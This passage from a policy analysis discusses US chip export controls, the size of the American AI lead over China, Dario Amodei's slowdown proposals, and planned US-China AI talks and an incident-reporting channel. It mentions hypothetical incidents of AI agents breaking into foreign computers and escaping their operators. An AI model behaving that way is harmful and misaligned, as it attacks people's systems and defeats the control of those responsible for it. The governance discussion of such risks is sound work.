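If the followers keep their full speed, the leaders can gain only as much time as their lead, however gradually they slow down. To get Amodei's extra year or two, the United States would therefore need a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic thinks a lead of that size is possible by 2028 if Washington closes the remaining channels. The measured gap is about six months. On these assumptions, his support for tighter chip controls follows from his wish to slow down.

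Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), doubts that the United States would ever decide its lead was large enough. Several people in Washington told her that stricter controls would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none had a clear answer when she asked how large a lead would be enough. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", a goal that doesn't specify when to stop widening the lead and use it to slow down.

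Qian thinks this is mainly psychological. Chinese models have consistently trailed on benchmarks, but people who fear losing the race turn to other evidence. Some point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. She replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that electricity is of little use without advanced chips. Others mention prominent researchers who have returned to China. Yet of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She warns that if a wider gap in model quality doesn't reduce these fears, people can always use "get ahead first" as an argument against regulating the pace of AI development.

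American politics gives her view some support. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes that would not consider any lead large enough to justify slowing down.

Many useful precautions would take much less time than the lead the United States already has. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei that the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions, and thinks it is larger than Amodei says. Anthropic has already delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Six weeks is less than a quarter of a lead of six and a half months, and Anthropic did not wait for a larger lead.

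The same calculation applies to Amodei's November proposal, which includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build the next one. If developers normally produce a new model every six months and the wait adds its full length to each cycle, a 90-day wait would slow them to two-thirds of their normal speed. A lead of 6.5 months would then last about 20 months, or 26 months with a 60-day wait. In practice, developers could do some of their other work during the wait, so the lead should last longer.

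Chinese developers might also slow down when the leaders do, because a lab that distils American models has less to copy if those models improve more slowly. If the followers dropped to three-quarters of their speed, as in the third row of the table, the time gained would double without any new chip controls. Nobody has measured how strongly Chinese progress depends on American progress, and doing so would help this debate more than another estimate of the gap.

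Qian's objection is therefore strong against an open-ended promise to slow down once the lead is big enough, but much weaker against a specific precaution that would delay development by a known number of months. Politicians who say they need a larger lead first could at least say how they would measure it and how large it would have to be.

A lead over China also does not reduce competition among American developers. Anthropic's nearest rivals are OpenAI and Google, which chip controls don't restrict, and the gaps among these companies are much smaller than the gap with China. Amodei's second step therefore needs government support, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down. The New Indian Express reports that he wants an exemption. Without an agreement to slow down, American developers could easily use a longer lead over China to race one another.

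### Whether controls help or hinder talks with Beijing

In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, which the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry described talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The talks and the channel were part of a wider package on tariffs and trade.

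The plans for the incident channel are modest. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. A likely case would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. None of this requires either government to reveal how many chips it has or what it is training.

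Washington and Beijing reached this agreement four years into the chip controls, so the controls evidently don't rule out talks. They may have helped a little, by giving Beijing a reason to keep Washington negotiating. Sastry and colleagues note that coordination could become harder as more countries acquire large amounts of compute, which is an argument for limiting its spread. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. On that view, a wider gap might make Beijing more willing to negotiate.

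Chip controls could as easily make Beijing less willing to discuss a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's September essay an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance. The newspaper would probably have been hostile anyway, but Amodei did ask China to discuss a slowdown while urging Washington to tighten chip controls on it. His November essay repeats both requests. A cap on compute at today's levels would also lock in an American advantage that IFP estimates at about 16-fold. Chinese negotiators would presumably want chips in return, and Amodei's plan rules out that concession.

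A mathematical model of such a race partly supports this concern. The model, described in the New Indian Express, comes from a preprint by the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. In it, two rivals decide whether to pause based on the gap between them, the value of winning, the harm from losing control of AI and how sure they are that the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up, as Amodei fears. According to the article, the way to avoid this is for the follower to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its chip supply doesn't achieve that.

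The model has only two players and four quantities, so it leaves out a good deal. Fewer chips would still widen the gap, one of those quantities, and give the leader more time. But the result suggests that sharing evidence about incidents could do more for an agreement than another round of controls. Beijing has its own reasons to worry about agents that escape their operators, and detailed reports from American companies might strengthen that concern. The incident channel is the obvious place to send these reports, if the two governments can protect the sensitive parts.

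Timing also matters, because the next round of talks was due in November, the month BIS restricted renting, and the trade truce expires on 10 January. If Washington trades chip licences for tariff concessions, Beijing will reasonably conclude that the controls are about commerce, and an offer to exchange chips for safety inspections will be less credible. Keeping the trade and safety negotiations separate would help, but the September package combined them.

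China may also be building controls that could be useful in a later agreement. In July, its Commerce Ministry reportedly discussed export controls on Chinese models with developers. These controls would need officials who can judge how capable a model is, and those officials could also assess AI incidents. The controls could also cover published weights, which American chip rules can't. However, the ministry may only want to keep Chinese technology from foreign rivals.

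A shared limit on publishing the weights of the most capable models would be easier to verify than a limit on training them, because anyone can see when weights are published, while a government can hide a training run in a data centre.
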